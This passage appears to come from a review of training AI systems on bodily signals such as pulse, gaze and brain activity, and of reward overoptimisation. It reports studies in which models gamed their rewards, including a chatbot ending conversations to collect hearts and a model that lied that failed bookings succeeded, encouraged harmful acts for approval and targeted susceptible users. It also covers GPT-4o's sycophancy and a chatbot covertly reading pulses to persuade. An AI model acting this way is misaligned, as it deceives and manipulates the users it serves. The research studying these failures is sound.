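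One way to avoid matching each reaction to a sentence is to give the whole conversation a single score, based for example on the user's heart rate before and after it. Every reply then gets the same credit, so a kind reply in a conversation about a funeral would count as a failure if the user ended up more upset than she began. The system would need a very large number of conversations to learn that kind replies tend to help.

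Random assignment is a more powerful way to isolate a reply's effect on bodily signals. The assistant can write two replies and show one at random, so that outside influences such as coffee or a doorbell affect both replies' results about equally. But randomisation doesn't remove side effects of the reply itself. A longer reply keeps the user sitting still for longer, which may slow the heart. If a slower heart rate is rewarded, training would favour longer replies even if they had no effect on how the user felt.

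### A simulated car that learned from drivers' pulses

When someone is startled or anxious, the body moves blood away from the fingers, and the pulse wave there becomes smaller. An early experiment, McDuff and Kapoor's *Visceral Machines* (2018), used this response to train a simulated car in a setting where arousal was useful. Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering through a virtual maze with a light sensor on one finger.

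A neural network then learned to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view of the maze. On the last quarter of each drive, which the researchers had kept out of training, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19. It predicted small pulse waves near walls and in tight turns. In one recording, a driver's pulse wave began to shrink before the car hit a wall. Such an early signal could be useful because a reward that arrives only after a crash doesn't identify which earlier turn was the mistake, whereas the predicted pulse wave gave the car feedback on every frame.

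McDuff and Kapoor combined this prediction with an ordinary reward for the task, such as the car's speed:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the task matters compared with staying calm. Suppose driving briskly has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse size of 0.5, while crawling has 0.1 and 0.6. With λ at 0.25, the combined reward is 0.575 for driving briskly and 0.475 for crawling, so the car drives briskly. With λ at 0, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, so it crawls.

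In all three driving tasks, cars trained on a suitable mixture of the task and pulse rewards learned faster than cars trained on the task reward alone, and learned to avoid collisions sooner. When the pulse reward had too much weight, the car stayed safe by barely moving. Starting with only the pulse reward and quickly reducing its weight also worked well, because the car learned to avoid crashes first and to go fast later.

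McDuff and Kapoor trained another car with a reward calculated from the exact distance to the nearest wall, to test whether the network had simply learned to measure that distance. The car with the pulse reward did better, perhaps because the drivers also reacted to speed and sharp turns. Engineers could probably write a better formula that included speed and turns, so the comparison doesn't show that the pulse contained information unavailable elsewhere. Most of the results relied on a network trained on one driver, though networks trained on the others gave similar results.

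The reward is higher when arousal is low, which makes sense in a maze where the main cause of arousal is the risk of hitting a wall. A chatbot trained the same way would learn to avoid good news and jokes as well as threats.

### Faces and error signals

Facial reactions can provide some information about valence. McDuff and Kapoor describe a 2018 study in which Jaques and colleagues used people's smiles to train a model that draws sketches. The trained model's sketches led to significantly more positive facial expressions in a separate group.

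Cui and colleagues used faces to judge how well a system was doing a task. Seventeen people watched a simulated bus move around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the bus's score, which gave them a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach the bus with their faces. A neural network learned to use their facial movements, nods and head shakes to estimate which of the three events had just happened. Its video clips continued past each event to include late reactions.

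Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects' identities hidden and tried to work out which object was worth most. Only one did significantly better than chance. The network also beat chance on recordings it had not seen, though the people in them also appeared in its training data.

The researchers then let the bus learn live from ten new viewers. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a bus that moved at random. In seven, its final best guess about the rewards would lead to ideal driving. Moving at random is a low standard, but the sessions showed that a system could learn from the faces of strangers who weren't trying to teach it. In a second test, people watched a robot sort objects for recycling. Averaged over all the viewers, the network's ranking of eight attempts agreed fairly well with the correct ranking (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation like Spearman's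 rho, was 0.70).

These viewers sat alone in a room with nothing else to look at. Cui and colleagues note that people who know a system is learning from their faces may change their expressions to control it. The network could learn something about what the reactions meant only because the researchers had a known score to train it on, and a conversation about someone's divorce has no such score.

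Brain signals can make it easier to tell which action a person is reacting to. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, it can record a brief change in voltage called an error-related potential. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded this signal in five people who watched software play three simple grid games. The software moved once every 1.5 seconds, so the likely cause of each reaction was obvious.

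A decoder trained on one game could detect the error signal in another. Before training began, Xu and colleagues collected people's reactions to sample games and used them to learn an extra reward for moves that people seemed to consider correct. They designed the method to tolerate wrong labels, because a decoder often misreads brain signals. They report that the extra reward made training 2.25 times as fast. A conversation rarely divides into moves with a single right answer, so this approach would be hard to apply to a chatbot.

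### Brain signals from watching and talking to AI

Two recent studies tested whether brain signals contain feedback suitable for training a system, but neither trained one. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, measured changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. Their 25 participants wore a headband that shone infrared light through the forehead while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. Sometimes the software performed well, and sometimes the researchers made it fail.

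Blood flow takes about 5 to 7 seconds to reflect brain activity. If a voice assistant spoke at 150 words a minute, a reaction would appear 12 to 18 words after its cause. The study partly avoided this problem because a failing game kept failing until the round ended.

Classifiers that separated good play from poor play reached an average F1 score of 0.67 when the same people contributed to the training and test data. Guessing would give 0.50. On new people, the average over six conditions was about 0.49, and calibrating the classifier with a fifth of a new person's data raised it to about 0.55. Overlapping time windows may have inflated the 0.67, as they can with stress classifiers. A product based on this signal would need calibration for each user and might still be only slightly better than guessing. Some participants said watching the software play was boring, which may have weakened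 their reactions.

Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*. Two men took part in a spelling contest led by a voice assistant, with words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". The researchers had first trained a classifier for each man to distinguish mental arithmetic from rest using his EEG. During the contest, the classifier's estimate of mental workload rose significantly over the ten rounds for one man. For the other, it rose until about the seventh round and then fell, perhaps because he gave up on the hardest words.

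The rise would fit a classifier that measured effort, but the words became harder in a fixed order, so difficulty increased along with time and tiredness. Longer words also take longer to spell aloud. Mixing the order of easy and hard words would have separated these explanations.

Two other men listened to the assistant complete sentences with expected or unexpected words, such as "mold" as the taste of a soup, while the researchers tried to detect whether each man agreed with the word. They had trained the classifiers on reactions to a cursor that jumped towards or away from a target, and the classifiers were right 67% and 64% of the time on that task. In the conversation, the classifiers' output fluctuated constantly and showed no clear response to the test words. The classifiers had learned to interpret a half-second reaction to a known event, and few events in a conversation have such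 clear timing.

### Gaze and mouse movements as feedback on language models

Developers already train language models on people's preferences between responses, but few users give this feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users click thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, they tested whether gaze and mouse movements could supply the missing feedback.

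One dataset covers 59 online workers who chose topics from a list and chatted about them with language models. In about half of the tasks, a worker saw two responses side by side and said which was better. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. A random forest then predicted the stated preference from features such as the time spent on each response and how far down the worker had read.

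Reward models that received only the text picked the preferred response about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, because both responses were usually good. Adding gaze and mouse data raised accuracy to 64%. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10.

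| Source of preferences | Accuracy of prediction | Average gain in quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The combination with the most accurate predictions did not give the best training results. Chang and colleagues suspect that the language models picked up errors from the webcam's gaze estimates. The mouse was most useful for long responses, where workers had to move it over the text to scroll. Surprisingly, predicted preferences worked better than the real ones they imitated. This may be because the predictions came with a level of confidence, which let the training method give more weight to clear cases.

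The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high because the researchers used all the data to choose the 50 most useful features, as Ayres and colleagues appear to have done in their burnout study. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. The researchers also describe splitting the data by comparison rather than by worker, so accuracy for a new user may be lower.

Even at 64% accuracy, the feedback could be useful if many people react to the same pair of responses. If they all preferred the same response and the errors were independent, the majority result from about 20 people would be right roughly nine times out of ten. But in a private conversation, each reply usually has only one reader.

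Reading time also resembles the engagement measures that bodily signals were supposed to improve on. Workers tended to spend longer reading the responses they preferred, but people may also read slowly through a confusing paragraph or an alarming claim about their health.

### What each signal was tested against

The table compares the eight projects by the standard that each used to judge its signal or system.

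| Project | Signal | Tested against | Trained a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and Kapoor | Finger pulse | Driving performance and collisions | Yes, a simulated car |
| Cui and colleagues | Facial reactions | Points earned in a task | Yes, a simulated bus |
| Xu and colleagues | Brain's error signal | Mistakes and learning speed in games | Yes, game-playing software |
| Santaniello and colleagues | Blood flow in the brain | How well software performed | No |
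| Mihić Zidar and colleagues | Electrical brain activity | Difficulty of words; fit of words in a sentence | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Gaze and mouse movements | Stated preference between responses | Yes, eight language models |
| Gellisch and Burr | Heart rate and HRV | One easy and one hard question, as a demonstration | No, adjustment during use |
| Shukla and colleagues | Gaze, pupils, HRV, posture and notes | Test scores and ratings of workload | No, adjustment during use |

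None of these eight projects trained a system on a bodily measure of its user's wellbeing. The sketching model that Jaques and colleagues trained on smiles comes closest, because a smile may reflect a moment of pleasure, but a developer can learn little from it about the rest of someone's day. In the other projects that trained a system, the signal represented danger on a road, success in a game or a preference for one answer over another.

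Success at a task can be a good reason to use a signal, and a developer can check it without asking about users' lives. But success can conflict with wellbeing when the task is bad for the user. A man who asks a chatbot to help him write an angry message to his brother may read the cruellest draft most closely and say he prefers it. A reward model trained on his gaze, mouse movements or stated preference would score that draft as a success, even if the brothers then stopped speaking to each other.

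## What goes wrong when the signal becomes the target

A bodily signal that is only weakly related to wellbeing can still help a system choose between options, but only slightly, and only while the two stay related. Once a system works to change the signal, it may over-optimise, so that the signal keeps improving while wellbeing stalls or falls.

### How much a weak signal can help

Suppose an assistant drafts 100 replies to a message, predicts how each would affect the user's heart rate variability, and sends the one with the best prediction. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy and wellbeing are also jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relation between them, then:

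expected gain in wellbeing = r × gain in the proxy

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the proxy and wellbeing. If r is 0.1, which is stronger than most of the day-to-day links between HRV and mood, the expected gain in wellbeing is 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a perfect measure.

| Replies compared | Best proxy score, on average | Gain in wellbeing if r = 0.1 | Gain in wellbeing if r = 0.5 |
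|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.39 | 1.93 |

With a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, the chosen reply would still be worse for the user than the average reply about 40% of the time. The standard deviation measures how much the replies differ in their effect on the user. If all 100 replies are polite answers to a question about train times, they hardly differ, and the user would never notice the gain.

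*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives an equivalent formula for a proxy that equals the true value plus independent random noise. High scores are partly due to lucky noise, so selecting for them raises the true value less than the score. But under this formula, a longer search always raises the true value on average.

That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The correlation has to describe how different replies would affect one person, but most field studies compare days or people. The relationship has to stay linear at extreme scores, where researchers have little data. The replies must resemble those in the study that measured the correlation, and the person must keep reacting to them in the same way. Searching for high scores makes all of these assumptions less likely to hold.

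### Extreme scores and long searches

The option with the best score is also more likely than the others to have a large error in its favour. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage depends on how common very large errors are. They treat the score as the true goal plus an independent error. When the errors follow a bell curve, higher scores remain a useful guide for a long time. When large errors are somewhat more common and the goal has an upper limit, the goal improves up to a point and then stays flat as the score keeps rising. When very large errors are more common than very good outcomes, the goal can get worse as the score rises. For such errors, they roughly estimate that even a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal would not justify choosing more strictly than the top 14%.

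Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They find that dependence between the two doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's effect when extreme values are rare, and they give an example of over-optimisation when large errors are common.

Wearable sensors occasionally make very large errors, as the Fitbit did during hard exercise. Suppose a developer records one reaction to each of 100 replies and selects the reply with the best reading, but on average one reading in 100 shows a huge false improvement because the strap slipped. There is a 63% chance that at least one reply has such a reading, in which case the developer will select a reply because of a slipped strap, regardless of its content. The expected gain in wellbeing then falls from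 0.25 to about 0.1. Recording several people's reactions to each reply would largely solve this problem, because a loose strap rarely affects all of them. It would not remove errors caused by the reply itself, such as when a long answer slows the heart by keeping people seated.

Training can go further than choosing from a list, because it changes what the system produces. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model as a substitute. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

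For selection from a list, the large model's score followed a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the responses have moved from the language model's original behaviour. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score then peaks at 1 when d is 2, returns to its starting level of 0 when d is 4, and falls to −1.25 when d is 5. A developer who saw only the smaller model's score would have no reason to stop at 2.

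Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more feedback reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in training methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Chang and colleagues used with gaze and mouse data, is one of these methods.

Sensors can supply far more feedback than surveys, but the benefit of extra feedback grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger stand-in for human judgement and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain a language model could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the gain by only about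 40%.

In both experiments, the stand-in's judgement was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a second source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they really want. With bodily signals, the second error is probably the larger one. More heart-rate data would help a reward model predict heart rate but would not make heart rate a better measure of wellbeing.

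Validating a signal before training doesn't solve this problem either. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training. In the traffic simulator, the goal was to shorten commutes and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When a learning algorithm controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than before. In the other three settings, the proxy also correlated with the goal until the algorithm optimised the proxy, and the result was again worse than ordinary behaviour.

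### Moving the signal by another route

No project in the previous section trained a system to improve its user's wellbeing, so the failures below for heart, pupil, sweat and voice signals are inferences from how the signals behave. Researchers have observed similar failures with emoji, ratings and simulated users.

Suppose a developer trains a reading app to choose articles, pictures and page colours that widen readers' pupils, treating wide pupils as a sign of interest. In a dark room, dimming the page widens the pupils more than an interesting article does, so the app learns to use dark pages. If the developer keeps the page colour constant, the app can still choose photographs of the night sky. If the developer corrects for the brightness of the whole screen, the app can choose stories set at night, since imagining darkness also widens the pupils slightly. After each correction, the app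 can still raise its score without choosing more interesting articles.

Meta observed a failure of this kind with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a chatbot to receive more heart emojis. People attached hearts to only about 0.1% of its messages, so the researchers first trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave predicted hearts a different weight in each. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

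| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations that weren't over, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, when a user said their day was going badly, both replies offered to talk about it. The baseline's reply ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the reply that the reward model scored higher ended with encouragement and a list of resources.

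Before using the reward model in training, the researchers tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users sent hearts. But the researchers had not directly optimised any of those versions for hearts, so the test could not show what would happen when they did. Users did send the aggressive version more hearts, but only about 280 more per million messages. The researchers saw no repeated goodbyes in the moderate version, so a small weight on a proxy can do much less damage than a large one.

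*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports another observed case, in software that names the emotions in a recording. The scoring rule rewarded correct words and did not penalise synonyms, so the model learned to list many emotions, which made it more likely to match the right ones. The researchers called this reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a flaw in a reward, and had to add a penalty for long lists. The software exploited a score for recognising emotion and did not change how anyone felt, but a company that used it to measure wellbeing would have started with a faulty measure.

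### Rewarding calm

A developer might reward an assistant for lowering people's heart rates, since stress tends to raise them. Suppose a woman is afraid of making phone calls and needs to contact her landlord. The assistant could help her practise the call or write an email for her. Practising raises her heart rate by 15 beats per minute in the first week, then by 12, 9, 6 and 3 in the next four as she gets used to it. The email doesn't raise it. After five weeks she can phone people without fear, but the assistant would have earned more reward by writing five emails.

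A longer measurement period wouldn't necessarily help. Even after a user had lost her fear of phone calls, a calm call would score no better than another email. Avoiding difficulty can keep the heart rate low indefinitely, so the system would have little incentive to encourage exercise, an apology or a first day at a new job. The same incentive affected the simulated car that McDuff and Kapoor trained on drivers' pulses, which barely moved when the pulse reward had too much weight.

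Sedating users would also raise the score. Beta blockers slow the heart, so a health chatbot rewarded for lower heart rates could be rewarded for recommending them to people who don't need them. An assistant could also raise its score in less dangerous ways, by suggesting that people lie down before every conversation or by speaking so monotonously that they become drowsy. Nobody has reported a chatbot learning to do either of these things.

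### Rewarding arousal

Some developers might instead reward arousal as a sign of interest. For example, a local news app might earn reward when its readers' skin conductance rises. The headline "Your street may flood tonight" would score better than "The library has reopened", whether or not a flood was likely. Reactions tend to weaken when people see the same kind of warning every day, so the app would need more frightening headlines to produce the same response.

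Suspense also raises arousal, so a slot machine might score very well on this measure, and such an app might hold back messages from friends and release them at unpredictable times. People would keep checking it, and their reactions when a message arrived would count as evidence of a good experience.

These examples are inferred, but people have made similar complaints about systems trained on clicks and viewing time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite researchers who argue that such systems promoted misinformation, polarisation and anger. Training on skin conductance instead of clicks could easily reward the same material.

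If the target were a moderate level of arousal, the app could meet it by keeping its readers slightly anxious all day, because mild worry can produce the same reading as mild curiosity. Such a target would still discourage both panic and boredom, and people often perform best at intermediate levels of arousal.

### People who manage their own signals

People can also change their signals on purpose. Suppose a voice assistant interrupts its answers to ask how someone is whenever he sounds unhappy. A man who finds this irritating learns to speak brightly. The assistant records him as happy, and if the company uses his voice to train it, the training rewards whatever the assistant did while he was hiding his feelings. Workers would have an even stronger reason to fake their signals if their employer saw the scores.

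A user can raise her RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, by breathing six times a minute, even while reading something upsetting, and the system would attribute the rise to the text. The assistant could also learn to begin every reply with "take a slow breath", which would raise its reward whatever came next. The advice might relax her, so the higher reading would not be entirely false, but training would give the assistant no incentive to improve the rest of the reply.

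People can do both, but we can only guess how often they would do so to influence an AI system they used every day.

### Changing the user instead of the experience

The failures described so far leave the user mostly unchanged, but a system that interacts with the same person for months could also improve its readings by changing that person.

Suppose a meditation app earns reward for the fall in heart rate between the start and end of each session. A user normally starts at 72 beats per minute and ends at 70. One day the app notifies her that she is about to lose a 200-day streak. This upsets her, and she starts the session at 82 and again ends at 70. Her heart rate has fallen by 12 instead of 2, so the app earns six times its usual reward.

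The app could also change when she uses it. If her heart beats more slowly late at night, the app would get lower readings, and so a higher score, by encouraging her to use it in bed, even if she then slept less. Over time, she might come to rely on the app and become anxious whenever she couldn't use it. Opening it would then reliably calm her, and her readings would look better than before she depended on it.

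These cases are also inferred. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a very simple simulation in which a system's recommendations gradually changed its user's preferences. Even there, raising the measure could harm the true goal. They argue that tests on fixed datasets cannot reveal this failure, because the users recorded in them don't change in response to the system.

### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns to do when it is trained to get users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on this feedback until its approval rating stopped rising.

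The simulated users approved of bad behaviour in certain situations, and the model learned to exploit this within a few rounds of training. When a booking failed, the model told the user it had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. When users wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them. In one group of conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did. The model learned to raise its reward by leaving out the risks, which made users more likely to try it and to give better ratings afterwards.

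In another experiment, only 2% of users approved of harmful advice. The model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice almost only to them. It did this even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible, so it could use other cues. A system that receives a person's bodily signals over several months would have many more cues, such as whether her pulse slows when the system agrees with her.

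Harm concentrated in a small group of users is hard to detect in an average. Suppose a change lowers wellbeing by one standard deviation for 2% of users and has no effect on anyone else. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. A randomised comparison would need about 39,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety data, but this had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about success and began to discourage people from booking at all, which was harder to detect. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers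 had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing.

The researchers used only simulated users and deliberately gave them exploitable weaknesses. They acknowledge that the situation in which harmful actions led to good experiences was unrealistic. The results show what a model can learn from flawed approval, but not how often this happens in products. Williams and colleagues found some of the same problems when they trained other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so these were not limited to one small model.

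### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Real users saw a milder form of the problem in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

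The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

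OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

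The trial users' approval was not an independent check, because the model's training had already rewarded approval. A company that trained an assistant on users' heart rates would face the same problem if it then used heart rate to decide whether to release the assistant.

Bodily signals might have revealed part of the failure. If the model made people angrier, their heart rates may have risen, and rewarding it for keeping them calm would have taught it to avoid angering them. But if a user felt relieved when the model confirmed a mistaken suspicion about her partner, the same reward would have encouraged it to confirm more such suspicions.

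### Are bodily signals harder to game?

Supporters of bodily signals can reply that thumbs-up and heart buttons are unusually easy to manipulate. A user chooses whether to press a button, and flattery can influence that choice, but she can't simply decide to sweat less. If an assistant lied about a flight booking, she might give it a thumbs up immediately, but her heart rate could still show her distress when she discovered the lie at the airport.

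Combining signals should help further, because each has different weaknesses. Dimming the screen widens the pupils but doesn't make the palms sweat. Slow breathing changes HRV but shouldn't make a voice sound much happier. If a system had to improve all the signals together, a trick that worked on only one would help it less.

Research on reward models supports this argument up to a point. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes work by Ramé and colleagues, who averaged several reward models to smooth out their individual errors and found less reward hacking. Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence that combining reward models can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, in one of the papers they cite, conclude that this reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

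As with stress scores, the benefit of combining signals depends on how much their errors have in common. Suppose four signals each have a correlation of 0.1 with wellbeing. If their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.2 with wellbeing, and choosing the reply with the highest average out of 100 would raise wellbeing by about 0.5 standard deviations. If the signals instead have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average has a correlation of only about 0.13 with wellbeing, and the gain falls to about 0.32. That is still more than the 0.25 from one signal, as long as the signals remain correlated with wellbeing.

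Combining four signals into one wellbeing score can fail because arousal affects all of them. Suppose arousal accounts for half the variation in each signal, and the other half is noise that is independent across signals. Averaging the four signals removes most of the noise, so arousal accounts for 80% of the variation in the combined score. The combined score is therefore a better measure of arousal than any single signal, which gives a system optimising for it a stronger incentive to change the user's arousal.

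A message that reads "your account has been hacked" can raise a person's heart rate, widen her pupils, make her palms sweat and raise the pitch of her voice. If the system is rewarded for arousal, all four changes will count as success, so a rule that every signal must improve would not prevent this. If it is rewarded for calm, an hour of dull television could satisfy the same rule.

Adding evidence about valence would help with the hacked account, since the person's words would probably show that she was upset. The system would then need to produce arousal that people describe as pleasant. But a winning streak at roulette could meet that requirement as well as a birthday party could, and offering another spin might be easier for the system than persuading her friends to visit.

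## Hidden sensing, products and the law

A system can also use bodily signals to change people's opinions, possibly without their knowledge if they are already wearing the sensors. Researchers at Adelaide University have tested a chatbot that did this. Companies and universities are developing devices and apps that read emotion, mostly with little evidence that the readings are accurate. Some laws now restrict the use of such tools.

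### A chatbot that secretly read pulses and pupils

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people aged 18 to 40 how far they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as education, social media and the cost of living. Each person picked four statements on which they held a clear view, then put on a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and argued for the opposite view in replies of at most two sentences.

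The headset contained a pulse sensor and cameras that measured the pupils, and participants wore it throughout. In two of the four conversations, the software also sent the chatbot figures at each turn for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since the chatbot's last message, along with their resting averages. The researchers instructed the chatbot to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, they removed both the readings and these instructions.

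Participants first had two conversations with the chatbot, one with sensing and one without, and knew nothing about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupils, and they had two more conversations, again one of each.

Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 with sensing and 2.33 without it on a seven-point scale, a difference of 1.42 points. Because there were so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.17 points.

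Participants' ratings of the statement also moved at least one point closer to the chatbot's view after 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%), compared with 12 of 46 without it (26%). These figures include conversations from before and after the disclosure, but exclude three in which the participant started at the neutral midpoint. On average, ratings shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's view with sensing than without it. Participants moved further from the chatbot's view in six conversations with sensing and six without.

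Positive mood and ratings of pleasantness did not differ significantly between conversations with and without sensing. Negative feelings were slightly stronger with sensing, though that result was borderline.

The experiment can't show that the heart and pupil readings themselves made the chatbot more persuasive, because the sensing version also had extra instructions that may have made it more assertive. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the version without sensing, and its conversations were slightly shorter. A chatbot with no sensors and an instruction to ask fewer questions might have been just as persuasive.

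An earlier test suggests that the readings did affect what the chatbot wrote. Four researchers judged replies without knowing how the chatbot had produced them. They saw adaptation to the person's emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both the readings and an instruction to use them, in 15% when it had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the readings. But made-up numbers might have produced the same adaptation. Giving the chatbot another person's readings would have tested this.

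After the disclosure, the advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Ratings of both versions also fell sharply. But the disclosure always came halfway through the session, because people can't unlearn it, so the change may partly reflect tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot. Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that sensing moved opinions less once people knew about it, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a difference. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

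The participants were recruited through university channels, argued about a different topic in each conversation, and rated their opinions again immediately afterwards. Some of the changes in opinion may not have lasted until the next day.

If the result holds up, a signal can help a chatbot influence people even if it doesn't measure their emotions accurately. Suppose the chatbot mistakes a man's interest for anxiety and responds in a firmer tone. If the firmer tone persuades him anyway, the mistake doesn't matter for persuasion. A company could compare two versions of a sales assistant, keep the one that changed more minds, and never check what its customers felt. The same mistake would matter much more in an app that reported the man's anxiety to his doctor.

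### Wellbeing prototypes

Prototypes designed to help their users have produced more evidence than most commercial devices. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a stress-support chatbot that received data from Oura rings. Sixty adults from a university community each had up to 13 conversations over four weeks. Half used the version with ring data, and half a version that remembered only their earlier conversations.

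Before each conversation, the software compared the previous day's readings with the person's average so far. It described each change in a plain sentence, and a language model turned these sentences into a cautious account of how the person might be doing. The software treated changes below 5% as stable. But resting heart rate variability normally changes by more than that from day to day, so the chatbot must often have been interpreting ordinary fluctuations.

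Scores on a stress questionnaire with a 0–40 scale fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the group with ring data and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The ring group started with slightly higher stress, so its scores had more room to fall back towards the average. The researchers did not assign people at random, and one of their two flyers offered the chance to try a smart ring, which may have attracted a different kind of volunteer. Mood improved about equally during conversations with either version.

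The ring data made the chatbot seem more personal. In the final questionnaire, 44% of the ring group praised its personalisation, compared with 14% of the other group. But its replies could still misjudge a participant's situation. In one conversation, a participant felt guilty about a few unproductive days. The chatbot had data showing more activity, lower heart rate variability and poorer recovery, and it replied that a fragile state of mind made sense when the body was under stress. The participant explained that they had used their energy travelling with a partner. The ring may have correctly detected physical tiredness, but its data could not show the cause.

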